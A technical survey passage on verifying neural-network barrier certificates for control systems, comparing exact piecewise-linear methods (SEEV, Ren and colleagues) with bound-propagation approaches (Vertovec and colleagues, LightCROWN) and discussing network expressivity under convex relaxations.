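Because this method searches over all permitted inputs, it accepts the 32-neuron aircraft network that dReal rejected under a fixed steering law. With position (x₁, x₂), heading ψ and turning rate u, that law is

u = −sin ψ + 3(x₁ sin ψ + x₂ cos ψ)/(0.5 + x₁² + x₂²)

dReal found the violation at (−0.20, 0, −0.73), which is on the edge of the obstacle to two decimal places. The steering law gives u ≈ 1.41 there, and b falls so fast that the aircraft would leave the certified set after about 0.003 time units. The violation is real for the certificate and the steering law as a pair.

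But without steering, b rises slightly. Based on the rates with and without steering, each unit of u lowers b's rate of change by about 0.93, so any input up to about 0.01 keeps b from falling. A safety filter would reduce the steering input from 1.41 to almost zero, and the certificate would still hold. The exact method checks whether such an input exists at every boundary state, and it verified this network in 7.35 seconds. Designers can then change the steering law without repeating the proof, as long as the filter stays in place.

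### From one piece to its neighbours

The 2023 method spends most of its time scanning cells and trying patterns. *SEEV* ("Synthesis with Efficient Exact Verification"; Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead finds the pieces by following the boundary itself. It pairs this checker with a training penalty that reduces the number of pieces.

The search starts with one state where b is negative and another where it is positive. Since b is continuous, the straight line between them crosses the boundary somewhere, and the piece at that crossing is the first on the list. SEEV then flips the neurons of that piece on or off, one at a time. For each flip, linear programs test whether the new pattern belongs to a neighbouring piece that the boundary also crosses. If so, SEEV adds the neighbour to the list and repeats the process until it finds no new pieces. The search needs no grid, and the number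 of flips is the number of boundary pieces times the number of neurons, or about 157,000 for 4,918 pieces and 32 neurons.

The search can only reach pieces on the same connected part of the boundary as its starting piece, so in a room with two separate pillars it needs a new starting line for each one. It may miss a hole in the certified set if the hole contains no forbidden state. This does not endanger the machine, because it would have to cross a checked part of the boundary to get from the hole to an obstacle. However, the filter may have no solution inside the hole.

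SEEV also saves time on the checks by running quick tests first. At a corner, it checks whether b rises on every piece without any input. If the inputs have no limits, it also looks for one input that pushes b in the same direction on all the pieces. It solves the full nonlinear problem only when these tests fail. The guarantee requires dReal for these problems, because an ordinary optimiser might miss a violation.

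The SEEV paper compares the new checker with the 2023 method on the same networks:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Pieces on the boundary | 2023 method | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 4 × 16 | 136 | 36.7 s | 0.65 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 2 × 8 | 2,200 | 179 s | 9.8 s |
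| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 298.7 s | 60.1 s |
| Test system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | over 3 hours | 22.4 s |

The first row supports the idea that the old method's running time went mostly to scanning. The old method took 631 seconds on a Darboux network with 15 boundary pieces, about as long as it took in 2023 on a network of the same size with 1,150 pieces.

Checking corners took measurable time only on the spacecraft, where it accounted for 14.3 of the 60.1 seconds. The faster tests were enough on the other systems. This is encouraging because the number of possible groups of pieces grows much faster than the number of pieces.

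The timings in six and eight dimensions show that SEEV can list thousands of pieces, but they are weak evidence about nonlinear machines of that size. The spacecraft model uses linearised equations of motion, and the eight-variable system is linear and has no control input. Linear dynamics make checking a piece far easier than it would be for a drone or a robot arm. In the SEEV paper, Zhang and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems and exact checking for networks without ReLUs as remaining difficulties.

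### One inequality per piece

For a system without a free input, the corners need no separate check at all. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, prove this for systems of the form ẋ = f(x), where f varies smoothly enough with the state (it is locally Lipschitz). Their theorem also assumes that the certified set has no stray parts without volume. Under these assumptions the set is invariant exactly when, on each full-dimensional piece that the boundary crosses or follows along a whole face,

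w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state of the piece, its edges included.

This is because f(x) is one vector that changes continuously with x. Suppose two pieces meet at a corner. Inside each piece, Nagumo's theorem requires w·f ≥ 0, where w is that piece's gradient. If both inequalities hold up to the corner, they also hold at the corner. Ren and colleagues show that a direction satisfying the inequalities of all the pieces at a corner always lies in the tangent cone, so the corner also satisfies Nagumo's condition.

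They describe the result with a second kind of tangent cone, named after the mathematician Francis Clarke. It contains only the directions that stay inside the set from x and from all nearby points of the set. At a corner between linear pieces, the Clarke cone is the intersection of the pieces' half-spaces, whereas the cone in the 2023 method is their union. The two cones can differ at an individual state, but if f lies in one at every boundary state, it also lies in the other at every boundary state.

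This removes the list of intersections. If n pieces meet at one point, they form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, more than a million for n = 20, whereas Ren and colleagues need at most n inequalities. Their count of groups somewhat overstates what the 2023 condition requires, since a group matters only if it is the full set of pieces containing some state. Where two switching planes cross on the boundary of a three-variable system, four pieces meet and form 15 groups, but only 9 of them matter. The 2023 algorithm, as written, still lists all 15.

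Ren and colleagues have two further objections to the 2023 method. The more serious one concerns its nonlinear programs. A piece passes if the minimum of an expression over that piece is not negative, but nonlinear solvers often stop at a local minimum. The solver may return a positive value when the expression is negative elsewhere in the piece. The checker then accepts an invalid certificate, so the implementation can be unsound even though the algorithm is exact in theory. This objection is weaker against SEEV, whose safety theorem requires dReal.

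The other objection is that optimisers cannot handle strict inequalities. The 2023 condition for a single piece applies only to the piece's interior, but the optimisation program has to include the edges. It therefore also tests any piece that touches the boundary at just one corner point, using a gradient that has no bearing on whether the state can leave. Such a piece may fail the test even though the certificate is valid.

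In their own method, Ren and colleagues use the optimiser only to refute certificates. If it finds a boundary state where w·f is negative, that state is a counterexample, even if it is not the worst one. If it finds none, dReal must prove that none exists, and a "δ-sat" result is inconclusive. For linear systems, a linear program determines whether a counterexample exists. They call their method the first that can refute ReLU barrier certificates. However, SEEV also returns counterexamples, which can be checked directly against the tangent-cone condition, so the claim is best read as referring to a guaranteed verdict from the algorithm.

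They also handle a case that the first validity condition misses, in which an obstacle lies inside the certified set. If the unsafe set is connected, does not touch the certified set's boundary, and has at least one point outside the certified set, all of it is outside. Checking this requires searching the boundary and testing one point of the unsafe set.

### What the timings measure

Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems without a control input. They proved 17 certificates valid and refuted the other 7. The longest runs in three to six dimensions, with one short run in two dimensions for comparison, were:

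| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Pieces | Listing | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 128 | 188 | 204.62 s | 204.78 s | refuted |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | 18,506.32 s | 19,686.48 s | valid |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 11,522 | 22,561.19 s | 22,571.44 s | refuted |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 18,601.99 s | 19,842.22 s | valid |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | 31,099.56 s | 31,112.56 s | refuted |

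The six-dimensional run in the last row did not produce a proof. After more than eight and a half hours, the check found that the network with two layers of 12 neurons was invalid. The optimiser took 13 seconds to find the violation, and nearly all the remaining time went into listing every piece before testing any of them. A program that tested each piece as soon as it found it could have stopped earlier, perhaps much earlier. The longest successful proof in six dimensions took five and a half hours, for a network with 20 neurons.

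The six-variable system is also much simpler than its dimension suggests. Its equations are ẋ = −x(1 + |x|²), so every trajectory runs straight towards the origin. On a piece where b = w·x + r, the boundary consists of states with w·x = −r, and there

w·f(x) = −(1 + |x|²)(w·x) = (1 + |x|²)r

The piece passes exactly when the constant r is not negative. A program could determine this directly from the network's weights, whereas dReal ran for 725 seconds on this check for the 20-neuron network. As a benchmark, the system mainly tests how fast the algorithm lists pieces.

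By that measure, Ren and colleagues' program is slow. It took about 4 seconds per piece on the refuted six-variable network, while SEEV took about 0.01 seconds per piece, including the checks, on the larger spacecraft network, which also has six state variables. The computers and networks differ, but hardly by enough to explain a factor of 300. One probable cause is the test for whether a piece counts, which solves two linear programs for every inequality that describes the piece. Ren and colleagues compare their program only with the 2023 method. Their program was about 25 times as fast on the three-variable system with one layer of 32 neurons, and 13 times as fast on the six-variable one with two layers of 8. On the Arch3 network with 128 neurons it was slightly slower, at 204.78 seconds against 198.17, although they write that it was consistently faster.

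Comparing verdicts is more informative than comparing times. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the 2023 program verified five of the seven two-variable certificates and none on the other three systems. It returned "unknown" for several certificates that they then proved valid, and it ran out of memory on six networks.

### Systems with a free input

Ren and colleagues' theorem does not cover systems with inputs, such as robots and vehicles. The obvious extension, which requires some permitted input with w·(f + gu) ≥ 0 for each piece at each of its boundary states, fails on the diamond. At the upper tip, u = −5 satisfies the condition for the right-hand piece and u = 5 satisfies it for the left-hand piece. Every piece passes, but the certificate is invalid. The proof for ẋ = f(x) relied on the velocity being the same on both sides of the corner, whereas this condition lets the two pieces use different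 inputs and therefore different velocities.

A stricter extension requires one input that works for all the pieces at a corner. This version is sound, because a velocity that satisfies all the inequalities lies in the tangent cone, and it correctly rejects the diamond. But it also rejects some valid certificates, such as the exact one for the vehicle that approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can shift sideways at up to 2 m/s:

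b = |y| + 0.2d − 1

At the tip of the uncertified triangle in front of the wall, b changes at the rate u − 2 on the right-hand piece and −u − 2 on the left-hand piece. The first requires u = 2 and the second u = −2, so no input satisfies both. The vehicle is still safe because it can pass the wall on either side by following the edge of the triangle. This corner satisfies the 2023 condition, which requires only that one piece have an input that meets that piece's requirement and keeps the state in it.

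The diamond's tip points out of the certified set, so a state there must satisfy the constraints from both edges to stay in the set. The triangle's tip points into the set, so a state there can stay in by moving to either side. An obstacle that a vehicle can pass on the left or the right tends to produce a corner like the triangle's.

The theorem applies again if we fix a controller u = μ(x) that varies smoothly enough. The system becomes ẋ = f(x) + g(x)μ(x), and checking one inequality per piece is an exact test. But this tests the certificate and the controller together, and the false alarm at (−0.20, 0, −0.73) can occur again. No suitable smooth controller exists for the wall, because the input has to jump from −2 to 2 at the tip.

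The two extensions are still useful together. If a boundary state inside a piece has no suitable input, the certificate is invalid and no corner needs checking. If every piece passes on its own and every corner has an input that works for all the pieces meeting there, the second validity condition holds. If every piece passes but some corners lack such an input, only those corners need the full tangent-cone test. SEEV's quick tests already settle many corners this way, but a checker still needs the list of pieces to find the corners.

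## Faster checking with guaranteed bounds

Exact checking spends most of its time listing a network's linear pieces, and networks with smooth activations such as tanh have none. A checker can instead divide the state space into regions and compute a lower bound on the certificate condition's value over each one. If the bound is zero or positive, every state in the region passes. If it is negative, either the condition fails somewhere in the region or the bound is too loose, so the checker splits the region and repeats the test on the parts, a procedure called branch and bound. Loose bounds slow the check by forcing more splits, but they never lead to a false proof.

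### Two neurons that cancel

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has two separate neurons that compute the same value, so y is always 0. It is a useful test for a checker that handles neurons one at a time, because the checker has to derive that they cancel.

Interval bound propagation gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value. For x between −1 and 1, both outputs lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds their difference between −1 and 1, which is correct but far from the true value.

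Linear bound propagation also records how each output depends on x. It encloses ReLU(x) between two straight lines. The upper one joins the ends of the curve and has the formula (x + 1)/2. The lower one is sx, where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. An upper limit for y combines the upper line for the neuron with a plus sign and the lower line for the neuron with a minus sign:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − sx

With s = ½, the terms in x cancel and y is at most ½. By symmetry, y is at least −½. With s = 0, the upper bound at x = 1 is 1, which is no better than the interval bound.

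| Range of x | True value | Interval limits | Linear limits, best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

Splitting at 0 makes the linear limits exact, because both neurons are then either off or on throughout each half. On the right half, y = x − x = 0, but the intervals still give −1 to 1 because they don't include the fact that both outputs are the same x. With intervals, a range of width w leaves an error of up to w, so getting within 0.01 takes 100 ranges.

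In a larger network, the checker repeats the same steps layer by layer. To find a lower limit for a weighted sum, it uses the lower lines of neurons with positive weights and the upper lines of those with negative weights. For an upper limit, it swaps them. The network's output then lies between two linear functions of the state. A linear function on a box or a triangle has its extreme values at the corners, so the checker only has to evaluate it there. Smooth activations work in the same way. For positive inputs, the tanh curve bends downwards, so a line joining two of its points runs below it and a tangent runs above it.

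### From values to rates of change

Bounds on b are enough to check the first validity condition, since a forbidden region passes if the upper bound of b over it is negative. The second condition contains the gradient of b multiplied by the dynamics, and ordinary bound propagation doesn't provide bounds on either the gradient or the dynamics. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend it to both in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

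By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product with one factor for each layer. With two hidden layers it is

∇b = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

where each W is a table of fixed weights and each D holds the slopes of one layer's activation functions at the current state. Every slope can be enclosed between two lines, like the activation itself. But D₂ and D₁ both vary with the state, and the product of two linear functions is no longer linear.

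Garth McCormick published a way round this in 1976. Suppose p lies between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂. Then p − p₁ and q − q₁ are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying it out gives

pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁

The right side is linear in p and q. Starting from p₂ − p and q₂ − q gives another lower limit, and mixed pairs give upper limits.

The square of a car's speed is a simple case, with p = q = v. For speeds between 10 and 14 m/s, the two lower limits are 20v − 100 and 28v − 196, and their average, 24v − 148, is also a lower limit. The upper limit is 24v − 140, so v² lies in a band 8 units thick, whereas interval arithmetic only places it between 100 and 196. Halving the range of speeds makes the band a quarter as thick, but the interval only about half as wide.

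Vertovec and colleagues start with the last layer and multiply by one earlier layer at a time, bounding each product in this way. The method allows any mixture of the two lower limits, and they use the average in all their experiments.

The dynamics also need linear limits. Within a small region, a Taylor expansion replaces f by its tangent at a central state c:

f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)(x − c) + R(x)

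A bound on the second derivatives of f gives a guaranteed bound on the remainder R, which is the error. For sin ψ, with the heading ψ within 0.1 radians of the centre, the error is at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005. If f has no usable formula, a bound on how fast it changes can replace the bound on its second derivatives. If f is a neural network, linear bound propagation applies to it directly.

McCormick's inequalities then bound the product of gradient and dynamics. Adding the terms for the control input and α(b) gives a linear lower bound on the whole condition, which the checker evaluates at the region's corners. Keeping the bounds as functions of the state helps most when large terms cancel. For the perfect car certificate under full braking, linear bounds give a rate of change of exactly 0, while intervals give a range from −4 to 4.

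### A mesh that adapts to the certificate

The regions in Vertovec and colleagues' method are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three, and their counterparts in higher dimensions. The researchers chose simplices over boxes because the second validity condition usually involves several variables at once, so cuts parallel to the axes fit it poorly. For each simplex, the program computes the limits and checks whether the lower limits prove the conditions or the upper limits show that some state breaks them, which refutes the certificate. If neither happens, it cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge. A graphics card can process many simplices at once.

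The mesh stays coarse where the conditions hold comfortably and becomes fine where b or the rate condition is close to zero. All the networks in the experiments have tanh activations, and the program certified the entire state space in every case:

| System | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
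| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.68 s | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Aircraft, fixed steering law | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.37 s | timeout |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.84 s | not applicable |

Barrier 2 has exponentials and sines in its dynamics, and Barrier 3 has a disc and an L-shaped obstacle. Only 2D-Control and the cart-pole have a free input. In 2D-Control, a point must avoid a disc. The cart-pole is a cart that carries a hinged pole and must stay within 2 metres of the middle of its track.

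The new program was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two systems where dReal finished, and it ran on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card from 2016. The aircraft result is perhaps the most striking, because general-purpose solvers had timed out on a tanh network half as wide. The advantage over exact methods for ReLU networks is less clear, because SEEV took only 20.6 seconds for an aircraft network with one layer of 128 neurons. Vertovec and colleagues call a comparison with ReLU checkers "not meaningful" because the networks differ.

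They also prove more than invariance requires. Their program checks the rate condition, with α(b) = b, throughout the certified set rather than only on the boundary. This requires checking more regions, but it guarantees that the safety filter has a solution everywhere in the set.

The cart-pole proof covers only states in which the pole leans by at most 30 degrees and the cart moves at no more than 3 m/s, and the requirement concerns only the cart's position. If the certified set reaches the edge of that range, the pole can fall past 30 degrees into unchecked states, after which the proof no longer holds.

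Two formulas in the paper, one of them for the control input, do not give valid limits as printed. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1, and its effect on b is known to lie between −2 and 0. If the true effect is 0, no input can raise b. But the printed formula uses −2 for both extreme inputs, which implies that the controller can raise b at a rate of at least 2. The correct version uses −2 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

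The other slip is in the lower bound for tanh on a range that includes zero. The printed bound is the tangent line at the left end of the range, which can rise above the curve. On the range from −0.1 to 2, the line reaches 1.98 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.96. A line through the same point with the smaller of the slopes at the two ends would be a valid lower bound. Both slips are easy to correct, and the results stand if the published code contains the correct versions. dReal has independently confirmed the results for Barrier 2 and Barrier 3.

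### Covering only the boundary

By Nagumo's theorem, a checker that only has to prove invariance can check just the boundary of the certified set. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers this boundary with boxes for a ReLU certificate and checks each box. A ReLU neuron has a slope of 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, so each component of the certificate's gradient has constant bounds within a box. Multiplying these constants by linear bounds on the dynamics gives a piecewise-linear bound, which existing network-verification software can use to finish the proof. Earlier methods computed this product with interval arithmetic and lost its dependence on the state.

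They also avoid trying every combination of extreme inputs by using a formula that takes each input's upper limit if increasing that input raises b, and its lower limit otherwise. The verified rate is the share of boundary boxes that a program proves. Hu and colleagues report a verified rate 20 per cent higher than that of interval-based methods, in less total time.

Their method assumes that the first validity condition holds and doesn't check it, because subtracting a large enough constant from b always makes the certified set fit into the allowed region. But this shifts the boundary, so the proof of invariance has to use the shifted function.

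*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LightCROWN, which applies a similar procedure to networks with smooth activation functions. It is named after CROWN, the 2018 method on which much linear bound propagation builds. LightCROWN introduces a new way to bound the slopes of the activation functions. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which peaks at z = 0 and falls off on both sides. If a neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 1, the slope is at most 1 and at least 0.42, its value at z = 1. These limits are exact and can be found without bounding lines. For other smooth activations, the program compares the slopes at the ends of the range with those at the few points where the slope has a peak or a trough.

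The experiments compare LightCROWN with a general version of CROWN and with BBV, an earlier branch-and-bound method. The CROWN version started from Hu and colleagues' code, but without the parts specific to ReLU, so it does not represent their method. The three test systems are a pendulum with two state variables, a Dubins car with three (a simple model of a steered vehicle), and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six. Their networks have one hidden layer of 6, 64 and 8 neurons. Each system has one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses deliberately unfavourable states. For α = 0 the verified rates and times were:

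| Training | System | CROWN | BBV | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pendulum | 91.1%, 62 s | 90.8%, 35 s | 91.1%, 62 s |
| Ordinary | Dubins car | 83.4%, 112 s | 84.1%, 140 s | 86.0%, 116 s |
| Ordinary | Quadrotor | 48.8%, 425 s | 48.8%, 421 s | 71.2%, 264 s |
| Adversarial | Pendulum | 99.2%, 28 s | 99.2%, 48 s | 99.3%, 27 s |
| Adversarial | Dubins car | 75.6%, 96 s | 75.7%, 84 s | 90.5%, 80 s |
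| Adversarial | Quadrotor | 37.5%, 1,503 s | 42.1%, 1,502 s | 92.8%, 903 s |

LightCROWN does best on the adversarially trained car and quadrotor. The abstract reports success rates of up to 100 per cent, but no rate in the published tables exceeds 99.3. Even at that rate, 0.7 per cent of the boundary boxes remain unproved, and a machine could leave the safe set through any of them. So none of these runs proved invariance, whereas all six of Vertovec and colleagues' runs ended in a complete proof.

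The rates fall when α is positive. For the quadrotor with ordinary training, LightCROWN's rate drops from 71.2 to 13.2 per cent as α rises from 0 to 0.1. α has no effect on the boundary, but each box also contains states just outside the certified set, and when α is positive the controller must push those back in. Invariance doesn't need this requirement, but it is sensible for a digital controller, which may overshoot the boundary between two steps.

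With a positive α and ordinary training, LightCROWN also proves slightly fewer boxes than CROWN on the car. At α = 0.1, it proves 47.9 per cent and CROWN proves 50.5 per cent. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' claim that their gradient limits are strictly tighter, because LightCROWN would prove every box that CROWN proves if its final limits were never looser. One possible reason is that LightCROWN limits the slope of the activation function with constants, and even the best constants can be looser than sloping lines. For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the slope of tanh ranges from 0.36 to 0.49, so constant limits must be at least 0.13 apart, while two parallel lines can enclose it in a band 0.003 thick. Vertovec and colleagues' method keeps such lines, but LightCROWN discards them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues mention that method and prefer their own as simpler, but they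 don't test the two against each other.

The procedure also loses precision in other places. The program looks for one input that works for a whole box, although different states in the box may need different inputs. Its bound on the Taylor remainder, as printed, uses the full diagonal of the box when half would do, which makes the bound four times as large as necessary. More seriously, the program can miss parts of the boundary, because it keeps a box only if b has different signs at two of the corners. If the boundary bulges into a box through one side without reaching a corner, the program discards the box unchecked. This could easily happen with the quadrotor, whose grid has only six boxes along each variable. Computing bounds on b over each box would prevent it.

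When LightCROWN stops without proving that the certificate holds in a box, it returns "UNSAFE", and the paper treats that box as a place where the certificate fails. But the result shows only that the limits were too loose for a proof. Vertovec and colleagues' program refutes a certificate only when the limits guarantee a violation.

### When the slope jumps

Ren and colleagues object to methods that treat the slope of ReLU as a step function, including Hu and colleagues'. They are right that the gradient version of Nagumo's condition requires b to be continuously differentiable, and that choosing a value for the slope at a corner doesn't make it so. The methods' verdicts may still be correct, depending on how each program handles the corners.

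The objection doesn't invalidate bounds over boxes for a system with a fixed controller. Ren and colleagues' own theorem supplies the missing justification by reducing invariance to one inequality per linear piece. When a box contains a corner, the bounds allow the affected neuron every slope from 0 to 1, including the slopes on both sides of the corner. If the condition holds for all these slopes, it holds on each piece, as the theorem requires.

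A free input complicates the problem, as the diamond 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| shows. No input keeps b from falling at its upper tip. If the tip lies inside a box, the bounds on the gradient include the value halfway between those of the two sides. With that gradient, the input has no effect and b falls at a rate of 5, so the box correctly fails the check. More generally, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that if every gradient in such a range has a suitable input at a given state, one input suits them all. The velocity under that input satisfies the conditions of all the adjoining pieces, so it lies in the tangent cone.

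The argument fails if a split runs exactly along x₁ = 0. The neuron is then treated as fully on in the right-hand box and fully off in the left-hand one. Each box gets a single gradient and its own input, both boxes pass the check, and the program accepts an invalid certificate. A split at 0 made the limits exact for y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), but here it causes the error. Vertovec and colleagues' printed rule for ReLU allows this error because it treats a neuron as on when its range starts at exactly zero. Their reported results all use tanh, which has no corners, as do LightCROWN's experiments.

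Trained weights are rarely round numbers, so a split seldom lands exactly on a corner. A program can rule this out by treating a neuron as undecided whenever its range touches zero. The objection applies most strongly to a checker that tests individual states and assigns one slope to each corner. For the diamond, such a checker could accept or reject the tip depending on which network represents the function.

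### What the speed costs

That safe treatment of corners leaves some valid certificates unproved, including the exact certificate for the vehicle in front of a wall. Any box around the triangle's tip, however small, contains the gradients from both sides, and no single input works for both, so the box never passes. With a smooth activation, the range of slopes shrinks with the box. Bounds therefore suit smooth networks better than ReLU networks, which are better checked piece by piece.

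Even a smooth certificate can go unproved if it meets its condition by only a small margin. Suppose the condition holds by a margin m everywhere on the boundary. A region passes once the error of its bounds is below m. For smooth functions, the error of linear bounds is roughly proportional to the square of the region's width, so halving m requires regions about 1.4 times narrower. The error of interval bounds is proportional to the width itself, so the regions must be half as wide. On the five-dimensional boundary of a system with six state variables, halving the margin therefore multiplies the number of regions by about 6 with linear bounds and by 32 with interval bounds. If the margin is zero, splitting may never end, so the program stops after a preset number of splits and the user learns only which regions remain unproved.

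The number of state variables matters even more. LightCROWN starts from a grid with 600 boxes along each of the pendulum's two variables, 50 along each of the car's three and 6 along each of the quadrotor's six. This gives 360,000, 125,000 and 46,656 boxes. The quadrotor's grid is by far the coarsest, and matching the pendulum's resolution would take about 47 million billion boxes. When a box fails, LightCROWN halves it along every variable, which creates 4 new boxes for the pendulum but 64 for the quadrotor. Vertovec and colleagues cut across one edge at a time, which puts the effort where it is needed, but the number of boxes still grows with the number of variables.

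In their tests with two layers of 64 neurons, each region took about a millisecond on the aircraft and slightly less on the cart-pole, so the number of regions largely determines the running time. The cart-pole has one more state variable than the aircraft and required 119 times as many regions. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the ratio could be quite different for another pair. But if each further variable multiplied the cart-pole proof's running time by 119, a proof for a six-variable system would take about a year on the same computer.

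## Training and designing networks that are easier to check

Proof time depends on the network's weights as well as the number of state variables. Two networks can compute the same function, yet a checker may get tight bounds for one and loose bounds for the other. If every useful certificate has a version that is easy to bound, expressive power and ease of proof need not conflict, and the difficulty is finding that version.

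### One function, two networks

Consider the function that equals 1 for x below 0, equals 0 for x above 1, and falls along the straight line 1 − x in between. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)  and  ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true values lie between 0 and 1. In the left-hand network, interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent and give a range of −1 to 2. In the right-hand network, the inner neuron lies between 0 and 2, so 1 minus its output lies between −1 and 1. The outer neuron then cuts off the negative part, leaving exactly the true range of 0 to 1.

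Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that any continuous function F on a closed and bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network for which interval bound propagation gives tight bounds. For any δ above zero, there is a network for which the method, on every box in the region, gives a lower limit within δ of F's minimum on the box and an upper limit within δ of its maximum. A box can be a single point, so the theorem includes the ordinary universal approximation theorem for ReLU networks.

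The proof cuts F into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice, which outputs 1 where F is clearly above the slice and 0 where it is clearly below. The network adds up "local bumps" on a fine grid, one for every box of grid cells on which F stays above the slice. Each bump equals 1 on its box and falls to 0 before the next grid line. An outer neuron then caps the sum at 1, as the nested neuron does in the example.

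This cut-off keeps the interval for each slice between 0 and 1, so no slice can add more than δ/2 of error. If F is above the slice throughout a box, a single bump covers the whole box, and the interval is exactly 1. So only the few slices near the minimum and maximum of F on the box can make the limits too wide.

Baader and colleagues leave open how large such a network has to be, but their own construction is enormous. Bounding the car certificate d − v²/(2a) to within 1 metre, for distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s, requires a grid spacing of about 0.1 in both variables. That grid contains 3.6 billion boxes, and the lowest slices need a bump for nearly all of them. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zi Wang and co-authors, 2022) gave a more efficient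 construction, extended the result to other activation functions, and provided the first results on how hard such networks are to construct.

The network built from a 3-SAT puzzle suggests that easily bounded equivalents are hard to find. For a puzzle with n clauses, the largest value of b on the cube is 0 if the puzzle has a solution and at most −1/n if it doesn't. If an equivalent network had interval bounds accurate to 1/(3n), a single pass would be enough to tell which case applies. A fast method for converting any network into an easily bounded equivalent would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

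The 2019 paper concludes from its theorem that if training does not find an easily bounded network as accurate as an ordinary one, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. At the time, ordinary classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The best interval-certified classifier was 49.49 per cent accurate, and its guarantee against small changes to the image covered 32.04 per cent of the images.

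### What bounds cannot do exactly

The theorem holds only if an error of δ is allowed. The usual network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, interval bounds give an output range of 0 to 2, although the true maximum is 1. Matthew Mirman and co-authors proved in 2022 that no ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every range, and that the same is true of any function that switches between increasing and decreasing.

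Baader, Müller and colleagues asked whether better bounds remove this limit. They compared intervals with linear bounds, with the "triangle" relaxation, and with methods that enclose several neurons jointly. The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU neuron. It uses the line through the ends of the curve as an upper limit and both 0 and x as lower limits. For functions of one variable made of straight segments, they report whether there is always a network with exact bounds:

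| Type of bound | Rising or falling throughout | Convex | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Several neurons jointly | yes | yes | yes |

With two or more variables, the triangle relaxation fails even for functions that are both convex and increasing. The counterexample is the larger of two numbers,

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

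When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Adding neurons doesn't help. Any ReLU network has finitely many corners, so somewhere on the line x = y there is a small square in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that, within this square, a linear function plus a single neuron can replace the whole network without loosening the bounds. The larger network therefore reduces to the formula above, which fails.

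The result matters for certificates because a vehicle avoiding two obstacles often needs the smaller of two functions, min(b₁, b₂), and a minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed. But the theorem rules out only exact bounds computed in a single pass. On a square of side s centred on the line x = y, the formula overshoots by s/2, so splitting the region into small enough squares brings the error below any tolerance. A branch-and-bound checker can therefore still prove a certificate whose conditions hold with some margin.

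Tighter bounds also allow more networks to represent the same function with exact bounds. For a convex function of one variable with ten corners, the triangle relaxation is exact for 1,024 different one-layer networks, because each neuron may switch on to the left or to the right of its corner. With linear bounds whose lower line is always zero, only one network of the corresponding form has exact bounds. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter bounds could find better networks. But they also cite evidence that tighter bounds make training harder to optimise, and in 2023 the best methods for training certified classifiers still relied on interval bounds.

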